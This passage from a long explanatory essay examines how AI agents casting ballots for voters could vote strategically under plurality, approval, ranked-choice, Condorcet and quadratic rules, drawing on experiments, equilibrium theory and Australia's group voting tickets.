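- the size of each of those majorities
- the order of those majorities by size
- who would win if everyone voted sincerely

The researchers measured the voter's gain over a sincere ballot as a fraction of the difference between getting their favourite and their least favourite candidate. They also calculated the gain of an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot. They generated voters' preferences in three ways: completely at random, with rankings that tended to resemble each other, and with a "spatial" model, in which voters and candidates had positions on a two-dimensional map and voters preferred candidates near them.

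| Rule | How it picks a winner | What the networks achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first choices | Large gains, even from first choices alone |
| Borda | Most points for places in the rankings | Large gains, and small networks learned quickly |
| Black's | The Condorcet winner, or the Borda winner if there is none | Substantial gains, apparently through the Borda fallback |
| Ranked-choice | Eliminates the candidate with fewest first choices, repeatedly | Small gains, though an ideal manipulator does well |
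| Nanson | Eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, repeatedly | Some gains, but none in the spatial model |
| Stable Voting | A tie-reducing version of Split Cycle | More gains with even numbers of voters, when majorities can tie |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat | Among the smallest gains, and none in the spatial model |
| Split Cycle | Ignores the weakest majority in each cycle, then elects whoever is unbeaten | Among the smallest gains, and none in the spatial model |

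Knowing which candidate wins each head-to-head contest was the most useful information for its size. Outside the spatial model, it was enough for large networks to gain from strategic voting under all eight rules, and adding the exact size of each majority helped much only under Borda and Black's. First-choice totals were nearly useless with six candidates, except under plurality. The networks also learned to gain from strategic voting under Nanson, even though it is another rule that is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow.

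Ranked-choice voting resists a poorly informed agent better than a well-informed one. A network that knew only the sincere winner made 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gains under ranked-choice voting, but gained roughly nothing or lost under Minimax and Split Cycle. Adding candidates generally gave an ideal manipulator more to gain, while the networks captured a smaller share of it.

Published polls usually report first choices, which are enough for an agent to plan a strategic vote under plurality but under few other voting rules. In the 100-voter example, an agent could see from the totals of 40, 35 and 25 that a B supporter should consider voting for C. A's supporters could also do better under ranked-choice voting by not ranking sincerely, but they would need to know other voters' second choices to see how. A company whose agents served much of the electorate could estimate those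 choices from its own users, and a committee member's agent might learn them from the minutes of earlier meetings.

The experiment may overstate how well a real agent would vote strategically. The researchers trained and tested the networks on elections from the same source, so each network had in effect seen thousands of similar electorates. A real agent would have to guess what kind of electorate it faced. The researchers also left open what happens when all voters strategise.

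### Whether agents would misreport

An agent with the necessary skill and information might still submit a sincere ballot. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates. The elections use plurality, Borda, approval, ranked-choice voting or Copeland, a rule that counts one-to-one victories. The model plays one voter and sees the other four ballots. In exactly half the elections, a strategic ballot would elect a candidate that voter prefers to the one a sincere ballot would elect. A program identifies these elections by checking every possible ballot.

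Each model votes in every election under four prompts: a sincere prompt, with an instruction to vote by its true preferences; a strategic prompt, with an instruction to get the best winner it can; a civic prompt, with a statement that honest voting is important; and an expert prompt, which casts the model as a specialist in voting theory. Comparing the votes across prompts would help separate models that won't misreport their preferences from models that try to but get the count wrong.

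The paper contains no scores for any language model, and nobody appears to have published any on this benchmark yet. It does give baselines for interpreting such scores. These range from a sincere voter, who never finds a profitable false ballot, to the checking program, which always finds one where one exists. Random ballots succeed in 22% of the elections where manipulation is possible, and in 30% of those under ranked-choice voting, so a model with a 25% success rate overall would be barely better than chance. Random ballots also depart from the sincere ballot in 93% of the elections where there is nothing to gain.

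The nearest evidence from elections comes from *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026), a simulation in which groups of 100 voters chose among seven parties, saw the totals and voted again. The study measured how spread out the votes were using the "effective number of candidates", which is one divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. Three candidates with equal vote shares score 3, and the sincere plurality vote in the 100-voter example scores 2.9. With one seat to fill, the score fell for all four language models, including from 4.2 to 2.3 for Qwen3-14B and from 4.6 to 1.5 for Llama 3.1 8B.

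This resembles voters deserting hopeless candidates, but the prompt had discussed wasted votes, allowed strategic voting and named the likely winner. The votes also bunched together when five seats were available under proportional representation, where far fewer votes are wasted and the prompt didn't name likely winners. Some models may have followed the crowd rather than voted strategically. Llama's score of 1.5 also suggests this, because strategic voters would normally leave two serious candidates in the race.

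Hoshino and colleagues have clearer results, although they studied matching rather than voting. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked employers or schools on behalf of applicants, with full knowledge of everyone's preferences. The researchers explained each rule to the models but did not tell them whether honesty was the best policy. When applicants chose in random order, the models were truthful 99% to 100% of the time. Under deferred acceptance, another strategy-proof rule, they were truthful 95% of the time on average, in settings where people are truthful about 55% of the time. Under the Boston rule, which can be manipulated, they often misreported preferences, and the agents that did so generally got a better match.

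This suggests that agents would lie about preferences less often than people do when lying gains nothing, and more often when it helps. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that designers may need to be stricter about strategy-proofness for agents than for people. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that an election with three or more candidates can be strategy-proof only if one voter decides the result or the voting rule involves chance.

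The pattern has exceptions. Gemini was truthful about 70% to 90% of the time under top trading cycles, a more complicated strategy-proof rule, and the models misreported more often when the same problem was about jobs instead of schools. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), one small model bid its true value every time it won under a strategy-proof rule (30 of 30), while another did so in only one of 30 wins. None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026, which are much better at this sort of reasoning.

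Whether an agent misreports probably depends more on its instructions than on any tendency of the model. A chatbot that declines to recommend any candidate, as ChatGPT usually does, won't recommend a strategic vote either.

### One agent or six

In the 100-voter example, C needs six switches from B's supporters to win outright, so one agent acting alone would achieve nothing if the totals were exact. Agents will have only a forecast. Suppose the forecast of 40, 35 and 25 is right on average, but the other voters' choices vary randomly around it and a coin toss settles ties. One switch from B to C then changes the winner about 4% of the time, and six switches do so about 26% of the time. With a million voters in the same proportions, A's lead is 50,000 votes and random variation hardly affects it. Even six thousand switches would have almost no chance of changing the winner. C wins only if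 just over a fifth of B's 250,000 supporters switch.

Small groups can change the result of a large election if the race is close. Xia finds that in an election with n voters, the chance that a group of g voters can gain by misreporting their preferences grows in proportion to g/√n and levels off when g reaches about √n, which is 1,000 for a million voters. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) shows that when all rankings are equally likely, a fixed group a few times larger than √n can almost always elect whichever candidate it wants.

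People who want to vote strategically together have to find each other, agree on a plan and trust each other to follow it. Agents built on the same model might not need to communicate, because they are likely to choose the same ballot when given the same poll, preferences and instruction to get the best result. This could be the biggest way agents change elections, since individual voters would still have to coordinate even if they had better information and more skill.

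Agents may also lead too many people to vote strategically. If all 25 of B's supporters get the same advice, and the agents of A's supporters don't react, C wins by 60 to 40 and B, the Condorcet winner, gets no votes.

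## Plurality and approval voting when every agent is strategic

When all of B's supporters switch to C, C wins by 60 to 40 and A's supporters get the result they like least. None of their agents can improve the result alone, because C still wins if one of them switches from A to B. These ballots form a Nash equilibrium, which means that no voter could get a better result by changing only their own ballot.

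Nash equilibrium predicts very little in elections, because one ballot rarely changes the winner. The 100 sincere plurality ballots are an equilibrium, since no voter can change the winner by switching alone. A unanimous vote for A is also an equilibrium, even though 60 voters rank A last. *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (Laslier, 2006) points out that any plurality result with one candidate three votes ahead is a Nash equilibrium.

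*Trembling toward Duverger* (Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) adopts a more useful definition, in which each voter believes that every other ballot has a tiny chance of going to a different candidate. Each voter then casts the ballot that would help them most in the most likely near-tie. If two candidates are well ahead of the rest, that near-tie is between those two, so the voter does best to vote for whichever of them they prefer.

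### Three plurality equilibria

On this stricter definition, the 100-voter election has an equilibrium for each pair of front-runners.

| Race the agents expect | Who gives up on their favourite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against C | B's 25 supporters vote for C | C wins 60 to 40 |
| A against B | C's 35 supporters vote for B | B wins 60 to 40 |
| B against C | A's 40 supporters vote for B | B wins 65 to 35 |

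Each result seems to confirm the forecast that produced it. If the agents expect a contest between B and C, A gets no votes, and nobody would guess from the count that A had the most first-choice support.

Whoever supplies the agents' shared forecast can therefore choose between B and C. An accurate poll of first choices puts A and C in front, so C wins. If a false poll put B in second place, B would win, and 65 of the 100 voters prefer B to C. A can't win while all the agents believe the same forecast, because A loses to either rival. But a provider could tell B's supporters that the race is A against B, and C's supporters that it is A against C. Both groups would then stick with their favourites, and A would win with 40 votes.

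### Whether the agents settle down

Research on iterative voting studies what happens when voters can revise their ballots after seeing the current totals, as people do in online polls. In *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting*, Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2016) prove that plurality voting always stops at a Nash equilibrium if voters move one at a time, votes have equal weight, ties go to candidates in a fixed order, and voters switch only to a candidate who wins as a result. With m candidates and n voters, this takes at most m²n² ballot changes, or mn if everyone starts with a sincere ballot. Voting stops because when a voter leaves a candidate who is not in the lead and makes another candidate the winner, the abandoned candidate can never win again.

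A voter who switches to a third candidate just to take a vote away from the leader can set off an endless cycle of vote changes. Unequal voting weights can do the same, even if everyone starts by voting sincerely. Meir and colleagues construct an example with voters of weight one, two and three. Votes at company meetings depend on the number of shares, so shareholders' agents would have no guarantee that their votes would settle.

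The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good result. The sincere ballots in the 100-voter example are already an equilibrium, so nobody changes their ballot and A wins. The average result may be better. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024) notes that Kavner and Xia found that iterative plurality improved average welfare, despite poor results in the worst cases.

Agents that read the same poll would probably all change their votes at once. Weigel and colleagues find that the votes usually settle very quickly when this happens. If everyone starts by voting sincerely and the second-place candidate is at least four votes ahead of every candidate below, one round of changes is enough. Every voter then supports whichever of the top two they prefer, and nobody wants to change again. With three candidates, a two-vote lead over third place is enough. In the example, C is ten votes ahead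 of B, so C wins 60 to 40 after one round. If voters' preferences are random, the chance that one round is not enough shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of voters.

Near-ties for second place can produce odd results. In one of the paper's examples, four voters prefer A, three prefer B but like A almost as much, and two prefer C but like B almost as much. C's supporters see that C is last and switch to B. At the same time, B's supporters see C close behind B and switch to A. The next poll shows seven votes for A and two for B, both from C's supporters. C now has no votes, so B's supporters return to B, who wins five to four.

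Other small elections never settle. In one with six voters, A and B keep alternating in the lead. In larger ones, the totals can repeat in a cycle of any odd length from three upwards. This is mostly a problem for committees, which have near-ties far more often than cities do. A committee whose agents revise their ballots would need a rule for when to stop, and that rule could decide the winner.

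### Drawing the line under approval voting

With three candidates, an approval voter's only strategic decision is whether to approve their second choice, because approving the favourite never hurts and approving the least-liked candidate never helps. As the first section showed, sincere ballots in the example can elect A, B or C, depending on which voters approve their second choice.

It takes surprisingly little to change the winner. Suppose that the same share q of each group approves its second choice. The totals are then

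$$A = 40, \qquad B = 25 + 75q, \qquad C = 35 + 25q$$

and all three equal 40 when q is one fifth. A wins if fewer voters than that approve a second candidate, and B wins if more do. C can't win as long as the share is the same in all three groups. A developer who chose a default cut-off for everyone's agent could easily decide this election without knowing anything about the candidates.

One reasonable default is to approve every candidate the voter rates above the average. LeGrand (2008), in *Computational Aspects of Approval Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting*, cites this as one definition of a purely sincere ballot. With three candidates, if a voter rates their favourite 1 and their least favourite 0, the second choice is approved when its rating is above 0.5. The method uses no forecast of how others will vote, so an agent trying to get the best result would not use it.

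### The leader rule

Laslier works out what such an agent should do in a large electorate. The agent needs only a forecast of which candidates will finish first and second. It approves everyone its voter prefers to the expected winner, and it approves the expected winner too if its voter prefers that candidate to the expected runner-up. It approves nobody else. Laslier later called this the leader rule.

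Under approval voting, an agent's decision to approve a candidate matters only if that candidate is in a near-tie for first place. The expected winner's most likely near-tie is with the runner-up, and every other candidate's is with the expected winner, so the agent compares each candidate with that one rival. In a large enough electorate, all other ties are so much less likely that the agent can ignore them.

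Suppose the agents in the 100-voter example start from a poll of first choices in which A leads and C is second. The table shows how they respond in each round.

| Forecast | A's 40 approve | C's 35 approve | B's 25 approve | Totals for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, C second | A | C, B | B, C | 40, 60, 60 |
| B and C level | A, B | C | B | 40, 65, 35 |
| B first, A second | A | C, B | B | 40, 60, 35 |

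The second row is the same whichever way the tie breaks. After the third row, B is still first and A still second, so the agents have no reason to change anything. B, the Condorcet winner, is elected.

The same thing happens with every other starting forecast. Even if the agents respond only once, B wins unless the forecast puts A in front, in which case B ties with C. The provider of the forecast therefore has much less power than under plurality, where the first forecast determines the winner.

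Laslier's theorem covers large electorates in which voters care only about who wins, are never indifferent between two candidates, and share a correct forecast without ties. It also assumes that each vote has the same small, independent chance of going unrecorded. If a Condorcet winner exists and has a single strongest rival, there is exactly one equilibrium, and it elects the Condorcet winner. If there is no Condorcet winner, no equilibrium without ties exists, because a majority always prefers somebody else to the expected winner. The independence assumption is doubtful for agents, since forecasting mistakes are likely to be correlated when one provider serves many voters.

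The theorem doesn't guarantee that voters will reach the equilibrium. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (Kloeckner, 2020) shows that they do, apart from ties, when there are three candidates and a Condorcet winner. With four candidates, they may not. In Kloeckner's example, 6,131 voters follow the leader rule, and the Condorcet winner comes second in every round while the other three candidates take turns winning. More than two thirds of the possible starting forecasts lead into this cycle, and it continues even if a small share of voters don't update their ballots.

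Such cycles were rare in Kloeckner's simulations when everyone followed the leader rule exactly. They appeared in more than 15% of some sets of simulated elections when voters refused to approve certain candidates whatever the forecast. Users might well give their agents such instructions ("never approve her"). In a 12-voter example, five voters insist on approving only their favourite, whom the other seven rank last. The winner alternates between that candidate and the Condorcet winner, so the result depends on whether the number of polls is odd or even.

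Approval voting still looks better than plurality when every agent is strategic. Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023) show in *Voter coordination in elections* that in large three-candidate elections, approval voting always has some equilibrium that elects the Condorcet winner, and that it gives better guarantees about voters' welfare. *Strategic voting in multi-winner elections with approval balloting* (Laslier and Van Der Straeten) extends the leader rule to committees with several seats. Under the extended rule, voters compare each expected winner with the strongest expected loser, and each expected loser with the weakest expected winner.

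### How people set the line

People don't follow the leader rule very closely. In *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments*, Scheuerman, Mattei and colleagues (2020) paid 104 online participants according to which of five candidates won in a series of hypothetical elections. Participants saw the votes cast so far and how many were still to come. In elections with one winner, only 25.6% of ballots maximized the participant's expected payment. Participants approved every candidate worth money to them 33.6% of the time, and only their top few 50.6% of the time.

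Participants did particularly badly when one candidate would cost them money. When votes were still missing, the best strategy was to approve every other candidate, including those worth nothing to them. Only 4.8% of participants did this when one vote was missing, and 17.3% when three were.

There is less field evidence. *Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of professional societies in which many members approved only their favourite, as if voting under plurality. It also cites a study of Doodle, a scheduling website, where people approved more meeting times when they could see others' choices.

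If everyone in the 100-voter example filled out approval ballots like those society members, A would win, even though 60 voters rank A last. In this case at least, strategic agents would instead elect B, whom nobody ranks last.

### Declared-strategy voting

The idea of software that votes strategically for everyone is older than AI agents. In 1996 the computer scientists Lorrie Cranor and Ron Cytron proposed declared-strategy voting, in which voters state their true preferences and a program works out the most effective ballot for each of them. Cranor's *Declared-Strategy Voting* gives the example of supporters of Ross Perot, an independent candidate in the 1992 US presidential election. They could have rated Perot highest without fear of wasting their votes, because the program would have voted for him if he had a real chance and otherwise might have voted for their second choice. Voters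 would not need to follow the polls to be as effective as those who did.

In the system LeGrand describes, each voter rates every candidate from 0 to 1 and chooses a strategy, which is a procedure for turning ratings and current totals into a ballot. In each round, the system runs every voter's strategy once, in random order, and updates the totals either after each ballot or at the end of the round. Whoever sets up the election chooses the voting rule, the update method and the number of rounds. LeGrand recommends approval voting here because it lets the program support a compromise candidate without abandoning the voter's favourite. According to the eigenletter, a newsletter, a strategy that LeGrand devised for approval voting in 2002 is the same as the leader rule.

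Together, the agents and the voting rule form a new rule that turns voters' reported preferences into a winner, and it can behave quite differently from the original. If agents start from a poll of first choices and then vote for whichever of the two leaders their voters prefer, plurality gives the same result as a two-round election with a runoff between the top two. With three candidates and leader-rule agents, approval voting elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

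### Misleading one's own agent

A voter seems to have no reason to lie to an agent that is already doing its best for them. The revelation principle, a standard result in the theory of designing rules, makes this precise. In an equilibrium, each voter has a plan for which ballot to cast given any preferences they might have. If agents carry out these plans, a voter who lies can only make their agent cast a ballot they could have cast themselves. Because the plans form an equilibrium, no such ballot would serve the voter better than the planned one. So if everyone else is honest with their agents, a voter can do no better than to be honest too.

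The argument assumes that the plans are an equilibrium, given what voters believe about each other, and that a lie changes only the liar's own ballot. The second assumption fails if agents respond to forecasts based on what voters have told their agents, because a lie then changes how other people's agents vote.

In a closer version of the plurality example, A has 33 supporters, C has 35 and B has 32, with the same second and third choices as before. If everyone is honest, the agents see C and A in front, so the votes of B's supporters go to C, who wins by 67 to 33. If one of A's supporters instead tells their agent that B is their favourite, the reported first choices become 35 for C, 33 for B and 32 for A. The agents then expect a contest between C and B, so the votes of all A's supporters go to B, who wins by 65 to 35. The voter who lied gets their second choice instead of their last.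 In the original example, eight of A's supporters would have to lie to get this result.

Leader-rule agents have the same weakness. Suppose that 11 of C's supporters in the original 100-voter election falsely report that they prefer A to B. In the reports, A then beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C, and C beats A. There is no longer a Condorcet winner, so the agents never settle. Starting from first choices, the winners of the first four rounds are C, B, A and C. Honest reports would have elected B, but the liars get their favourite, C, if the system stops after four rounds, and their least favourite, A, if it stops after three.

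More sophisticated agents can't remove every case like this. The combined system still turns reported preferences into a winner, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies unless the system involves chance.

Agents can give people a new reason to lie. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies agents that learn by playing a game against each other many times. In one example, two firms have equal costs, and each reports its cost per unit to an agent, which then decides how much to produce. With honest reports, each firm earns 1/36. If one firm claims a cost of 3/8 instead of the true 1/2, its agent produces more, the other agent cuts back, and the firm that lied earns 1/32. But if each firm reports the cost that is best for it given the other's report, each earns only 1/50.

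They also report that users can gain by misreporting to their agents in repeated second-price auctions, where honest bidding is normally the best strategy, but prefer to be honest with their agents in first-price auctions, where honest bidding is normally a mistake. Agents have less chance to learn from each other in a one-off election, so these results apply better to organisations that vote every week.

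Declared-strategy voting removes the reason to lie in one useful case. LeGrand, Roden and Cytron, in *Nonmanipulable collective decision-making for games*, consider a group that sets a number between 0% and 100% by averaging its members' proposals. Three members want 25%, 40% and 70%. Honest proposals average 45%, but the third member can raise that to 55% by proposing 100%. If software votes strategically for all three, it settles on proposals of 0%, 20% and 100%, which average 40%. The third member's software already proposes the maximum, so that member gains nothing by lying to it. LeGrand and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of members, provided each has one ideal figure and always prefers results closer to it. A committee could set a budget this way, but voters choosing among candidates often don't have such preferences.

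### Which claims about the two rules survive

Plurality remains strategy-proof with two candidates. With more candidates, sincere ballots can elect someone who would lose to every rival head-to-head, as they elect A. This is one of plurality's best-known faults, and strategic agents avoid it if they all expect the same two-way race.

When every agent is strategic, plurality voting no longer guarantees that a candidate who is the first choice of a majority wins. If 60 of 100 voters prefer the same candidate but everyone's agent expects a race between two others, that candidate gets no votes, and no agent has a reason to change its vote alone. An accurate poll of first choices would prevent this, so plurality depends heavily on good polling when agents are strategic.

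Under approval voting, voters never have to abandon their favourite, even when every agent is strategic. Supporters also say it tends to elect Condorcet winners. For strategic agents, this is true at Laslier's equilibrium, but they may not reach that equilibrium with four or more candidates. A majority's first choice is always a Condorcet winner, so it also wins at that equilibrium.

However, the totals no longer show how many voters find each candidate acceptable. At equilibrium, each losing candidate's total is the number of voters who prefer that candidate to the winner, and the winner's total is the number who prefer the winner to the runner-up. In the example, B wins with 60 approvals. The other 40 voters might also be happy with B, but their agents did not approve B because they compared B only with A, the runner-up, whom these voters prefer.

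## Ranked-choice and pairwise-majority voting with rankings written by agents

Ranking candidates takes voters more effort than approving them. Ranking three candidates is quick, but few people have an opinion about who should come 14th out of 20, so many voters stop after a few names. If all the candidates a voter ranked are eliminated, the ballot is exhausted and doesn't count in later rounds. An agent could rank every candidate, however long the list.

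### Ballots that run out

Portland, Oregon, elects three council members from each district by a multi-seat form of ranked-choice voting. According to *Simpler Than You Think* (2026), fewer than 1% of ballots were exhausted, meaning they had no ranked candidates left in the race, in the early rounds, but 47% were by the final eliminations. In Districts 1, 2 and 4, exhausted ballots outnumbered the votes that trailing candidates needed to win in every case where the researchers could calculate that number. Completing the ballots could have changed the winners, but only if enough of them ranked the same challenger above all three winners. The researchers consider this much coordination hard to achieve. It would be easier if one company's agents had written the missing rankings.

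The Australian Electoral Commission's *Exhaustion* examines the 2016 Senate election, in which 49% of ballot papers were exhausted, meaning they ran out of ranked candidates who could still receive the vote. Only 7.5% of the vote was lost this way, because in a multi-seat count a ballot that has helped elect someone is transferred at a fraction of its original value. The exhaustion rate rose with the number of options on the ballot paper (a correlation of 0.94), as one would expect if voters stop because ranking is tedious.

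Exhausted ballots can change the winner. In the 100-voter example, C beats A 60 to 40 because the votes of B's 25 supporters transfer to C. If 21 of those supporters had ranked nobody after B, their ballots would have been exhausted and A would have won 40 to 39. Agents that knew these voters' second choices could have prevented this by including them in the rankings.

But a wrong second choice does twice the damage of a blank one, because it takes a vote from C and gives one to A. If agents wrongly rank A second for 11 of B's supporters, A wins by 51 to 49. With two candidates left, filling in a blank helps the voter on average only if the agent is right more than half the time. Agents should manage that easily for well-known candidates, but those that filled in Aarau's 33-project budget ballots did little better than guessing.

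Some voters also stop ranking on purpose. The Electoral Commission points out that a voter may not want to help any of the remaining candidates, and an agent that completes this voter's ranking overrules that decision. Complete rankings also don't prevent the rule from eliminating the Condorcet winner first, as happens to B in the example, where every ballot is complete.

### What a coordinated group can gain

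If everyone votes sincerely, ranked-choice voting elects C, the candidate A's 40 supporters like least. If eight of those supporters rank B first instead, C has 35 first-place votes, B has 33 and A has 32. A drops out, A's 32 ballots go to B, and B beats C by 65 to 35. All of A's supporters prefer this to a win for C. Seven switches would not be enough, because B would have one vote fewer than A and would drop out.

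The plan is also quite safe, because C wins as before if fewer than eight voters take part, and B still wins if more do. Agents that share a provider could more easily than people coordinate the eight votes and learn the second choices that make the plan work.

Coordination has a very different effect under minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. With sincere ballots, B loses no pairwise contest, so B wins. C's 35 supporters might try to hurt B by ranking B last, a tactic called burying.

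| Contest | Sincere ballots | C's supporters rank B last |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | B wins 60 to 40 | A wins 75 to 25 |
| B against C | B wins 65 to 35 | B wins 65 to 35 |
| A against C | C wins 60 to 40 | C wins 60 to 40 |

Each candidate now loses one pairwise contest. A loses by 20 votes, C by 30 and B by 50, so A wins with the smallest defeat, which is the worst result for the voters who buried B. B still wins if fewer than 20 of them bury it, and A wins if more than 20 do. They can't elect C however many of them do it, because the other 65 voters all rank B above C. A's supporters can't gain by misreporting either. If 16 or more of them bury B, C beats both rivals.

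Burying does work under minimax in other electorates. Suppose A has 30 supporters, C has 45 and B still has 25, with the same second and third choices as before. B is again the Condorcet winner, but C wins the election if at least 26 of C's supporters rank B last, because B's defeat by A is then larger than C's ten-vote defeat by B. A's supporters can respond by ranking B above A. Even if all 45 of C's supporters bury B, B still wins if 21 of A's supporters do this.

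So coordinated agents have different opportunities under the two rules. Under ranked-choice voting, C's supporters gain nothing by burying B, because officials don't look at their second choices while C is still in the race. To gain, a group has to move its favourite out of first place, as the eight did. Under minimax, a group can keep its favourite first and rearrange the rest.

Ranked-choice voting can be safer than minimax against groups of manipulators, although minimax looks safer in the example and single manipulators gained little under it in the neural-network tests. James Green-Armytage, Nicolaus Tideman and Rafael Cosman, in *Statistical evaluation of voting rules* (2016), simulated many kinds of electorate and found ranked-choice voting among the rules most resistant to strategic voting. That resistance probably has little to do with how hard it is to compute a strategic ballot.

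### When more support or more votes backfire

Ranked-choice voting fails monotonicity, which means that a candidate can lose because some voters ranked that candidate higher. In the closer electorate from the previous section, A has 33 supporters, C has 35 and B has 32, so B drops out and C wins by 67 to 33. If two of A's supporters come to like C best and move C to the top of their ballots, A has 31 first places and drops out instead of B. A's remaining ballots go to B, who beats C by 63 to 37.

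In the no-show paradox, which Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams described in 1983, voters can get a better result by staying at home than by voting sincerely. In the same closer electorate, if two of A's supporters don't vote, A again drops out first and B beats C by 63 to 35. The two abstainers get their second choice instead of their last. In the original example, 16 of A's supporters would have to stay at home. The paradox occurred in Alaska's special election in August 2022, when several thousand of Sarah Palin's supporters who preferred Nick Begich to Mary Peltola could have elected Begich by not voting.

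Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet rule also has the no-show paradox when there are at least four candidates and enough voters. With three candidates, minimax avoids it.

An agent told to get the best result never needs to abstain under ranked-choice voting or minimax, because it can rank first whichever candidate would win without its vote, and that candidate will still win. Under ranked-choice voting, the extra ballot stays with that candidate throughout, so the others are eliminated in the same order. Under minimax, the ballot reduces the candidate's worst defeat by one vote and can't reduce anyone else's by more. Voting this way can also change the result with fewer voters than abstaining would take. In the original example, eight of A's supporters can elect B by ranking B first, while sixteen would have to stay at home to do the same.

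An agent told to report its voter's preferences has a harder choice, because a sincere ballot may hurt the voter. Submitting the ballot anyway is a sensible default. One ballot rarely decides a large election, the forecast may be wrong, and a voter who finds no vote on record can't easily tell whether the agent abstained deliberately or failed. In a small committee with reliable information, the agent should explain the problem and let the voter decide whether to vote sincerely, vote strategically or leave that contest blank.

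### Australia's group voting tickets

Australians delegated most of their rankings long before AI. Senate elections used to produce many invalid ballots, and the Australian Electoral Office apparently invented the group voting ticket in 1983 to solve this, according to The Tally Room's *The final blow to group voting tickets* (2026).

From 1984, a thick line divided the Australian Senate ballot paper. Voters could rank the candidates themselves below the line, where they had to number 90% of the boxes, or put a single 1 next to a party above it. Officials counted a ballot marked above the line as the complete ranking that the party had registered. The election analyst Antony Green estimates in *The Senate results* that about 95% of voters voted above the line between 1984 and 2013. In 2013 the figure was 96.49%, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Senate Group Voting Ticket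 Usage*.

Victoria's 2013 Senate ballot paper had 97 candidates, so a voter who ranked them personally had to number close to 90 boxes. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Senate Group Voting Ticket Usage in Victoria* lists five parties with no ticket votes, presumably because they had no registered ticket. Each received fewer than 400 of the state's 3.4 million valid votes. It seems that hardly anyone would rank that many candidates by hand to support a small party.

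Parties soon learned to trade their rankings. Suppose ten parties with 2% each agree to rank one another above the large parties. As each one drops out, its votes pass to the rest, and the last one left ends up with 20%, more than the one seventh or so of a state's vote that a Senate seat normally took. The parties don't need to persuade their voters to cooperate, because almost all of them have already accepted their party's ranking. Green notes that even parties with tiny campaigns could reliably deliver their preferences.

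The best-known beneficiary was Ricky Muir of the Australian Motoring Enthusiast Party, who won a Victorian seat in 2013. The Australian Electoral Commission's *First Preferences by Candidate for Victoria* lists 17,122 first preferences for the party, or 0.51%, when a seat required 483,076 votes. More than 96% of the votes Muir needed had to come from voters who ranked someone else first. The count took 291 steps. According to the AustralianPolitics page *Ricky Muir*, he won through a complex series of preference deals. Green counts nine candidates who won in 2013 after starting behind rivals, some of whom had many times more first preferences.

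In 2014 a federal parliamentary committee recommended letting voters rank parties above the line themselves. The Parliament of Australia's *Analysis and recommendations* presents this as the option that gave voters the most choice. The 2016 reforms ended the tickets and introduced instructions to number at least six parties above the line or 12 candidates below it. Only two candidates came from behind to win that year, and none did in 2019. But exhausted votes, which had not exceeded 0.1% in any state since 2001, rose to 7.5% nationally. The tickets had kept ballots in the count by letting parties decide where they went.

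Victoria kept group voting tickets for its upper house for another ten years. Georgie Purcell of the Animal Justice Party won a seat in 2022 with 1.5% of first preferences, according to The Queenslander's *Upper-house vote change could hand One Nation power* (2026). The Electoral Matters Committee concluded in *Victoria's Upper House electoral system* (December 2025) that the tickets "have undermined trust in the electoral system" and that people did not know or understand how their votes counted. The committee also expected small parties to find it harder to win seats without the tickets.

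The state parliament abolished the tickets on 11 August 2026, according to the Victorian Electoral Commission's *2026 Electoral Act amendments*. Voters must now number at least five boxes, above or below the line, and first did so on 28 November. That election had 303 candidates, down from 454 in 2022. The Tally Room's *Victorian upper house ballot papers shrink to 16-year low* (2026) calculates that five choices covered 33% to 45% of the groups on each ballot paper, up from 22% on most ballot papers in 2022, which should leave fewer exhausted votes. A bill that passed the upper house in September also removes tickets from City of Melbourne council elections, which are probably the last elections for public office in Australia to use them.

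### Party rankings and personal rankings

A ticket gave everyone who chose a party the same ranking, whatever they thought of the other parties. Australians' behaviour after 2016 suggests that many would have ranked the parties differently. Parties still hand out how-to-vote cards with a recommended order, but voters have to copy it themselves. Crikey reported that only 27.43% of Coalition voters, 12.68% of Labor voters and 9.41% of Greens voters followed their party's card in 2016. Some of the others may never have received a card, so these figures don't measure disagreement exactly.

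Recommendations still seem to have a large effect, even on voters who don't copy them exactly. In 2025 the Coalition recommended preferences for Pauline Hanson's One Nation in every state for the first time. Green reports that between the 2022 and 2025 elections, the share of Liberal preferences in New South Wales that went to One Nation rather than Labor rose from 30.5% to 65.6%, while the share that ran out before reaching either party fell from 45.5% to 16.3%. One Nation won a seat there by 17,326 votes.

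The share reaching One Nation also rose in Western Australia, from 34.4% to 64.2%. The analyst Kevin Bonham (2025) calculates that at most 25.1% of the ballot papers in the Liberal surplus there (the votes left over after the party had filled its seats) matched a Liberal or National card. Direct copying therefore probably can't explain the whole increase. Bonham suggests that publicity about the recommendation may have influenced other voters. A ranking that an agent merely suggests could have a similar influence.

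Unlike a party's ticket, a personal agent can rank the party's main ally last for a voter who dislikes that ally. This advantage shrinks further down the ballot, where the agent has less information about the voter's preferences. If agents fill the lower places from a party's recommendation or the underlying model's ordering, thousands of voters will submit the same lower rankings, much as they did with tickets. Parties had to register their tickets, so anyone could look up where a vote would go. An agent could provide similar transparency by showing its voter which places it guessed, and it could leave those places blank if the voter prefers and the rules allow it.

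## Quadratic voting when agents spend the credits

To fill in a quadratic ballot, an agent has to estimate the strength of its voter's preferences as well as their order, and then decide how much of the budget to spend on each one.

### Why the price is quadratic

Suppose a voter would gain u, measured in money, if a proposal passed, and each vote has the same small chance p of deciding the result. Buying v votes is then worth p·u·v on average and costs v², so the voter wants to maximize

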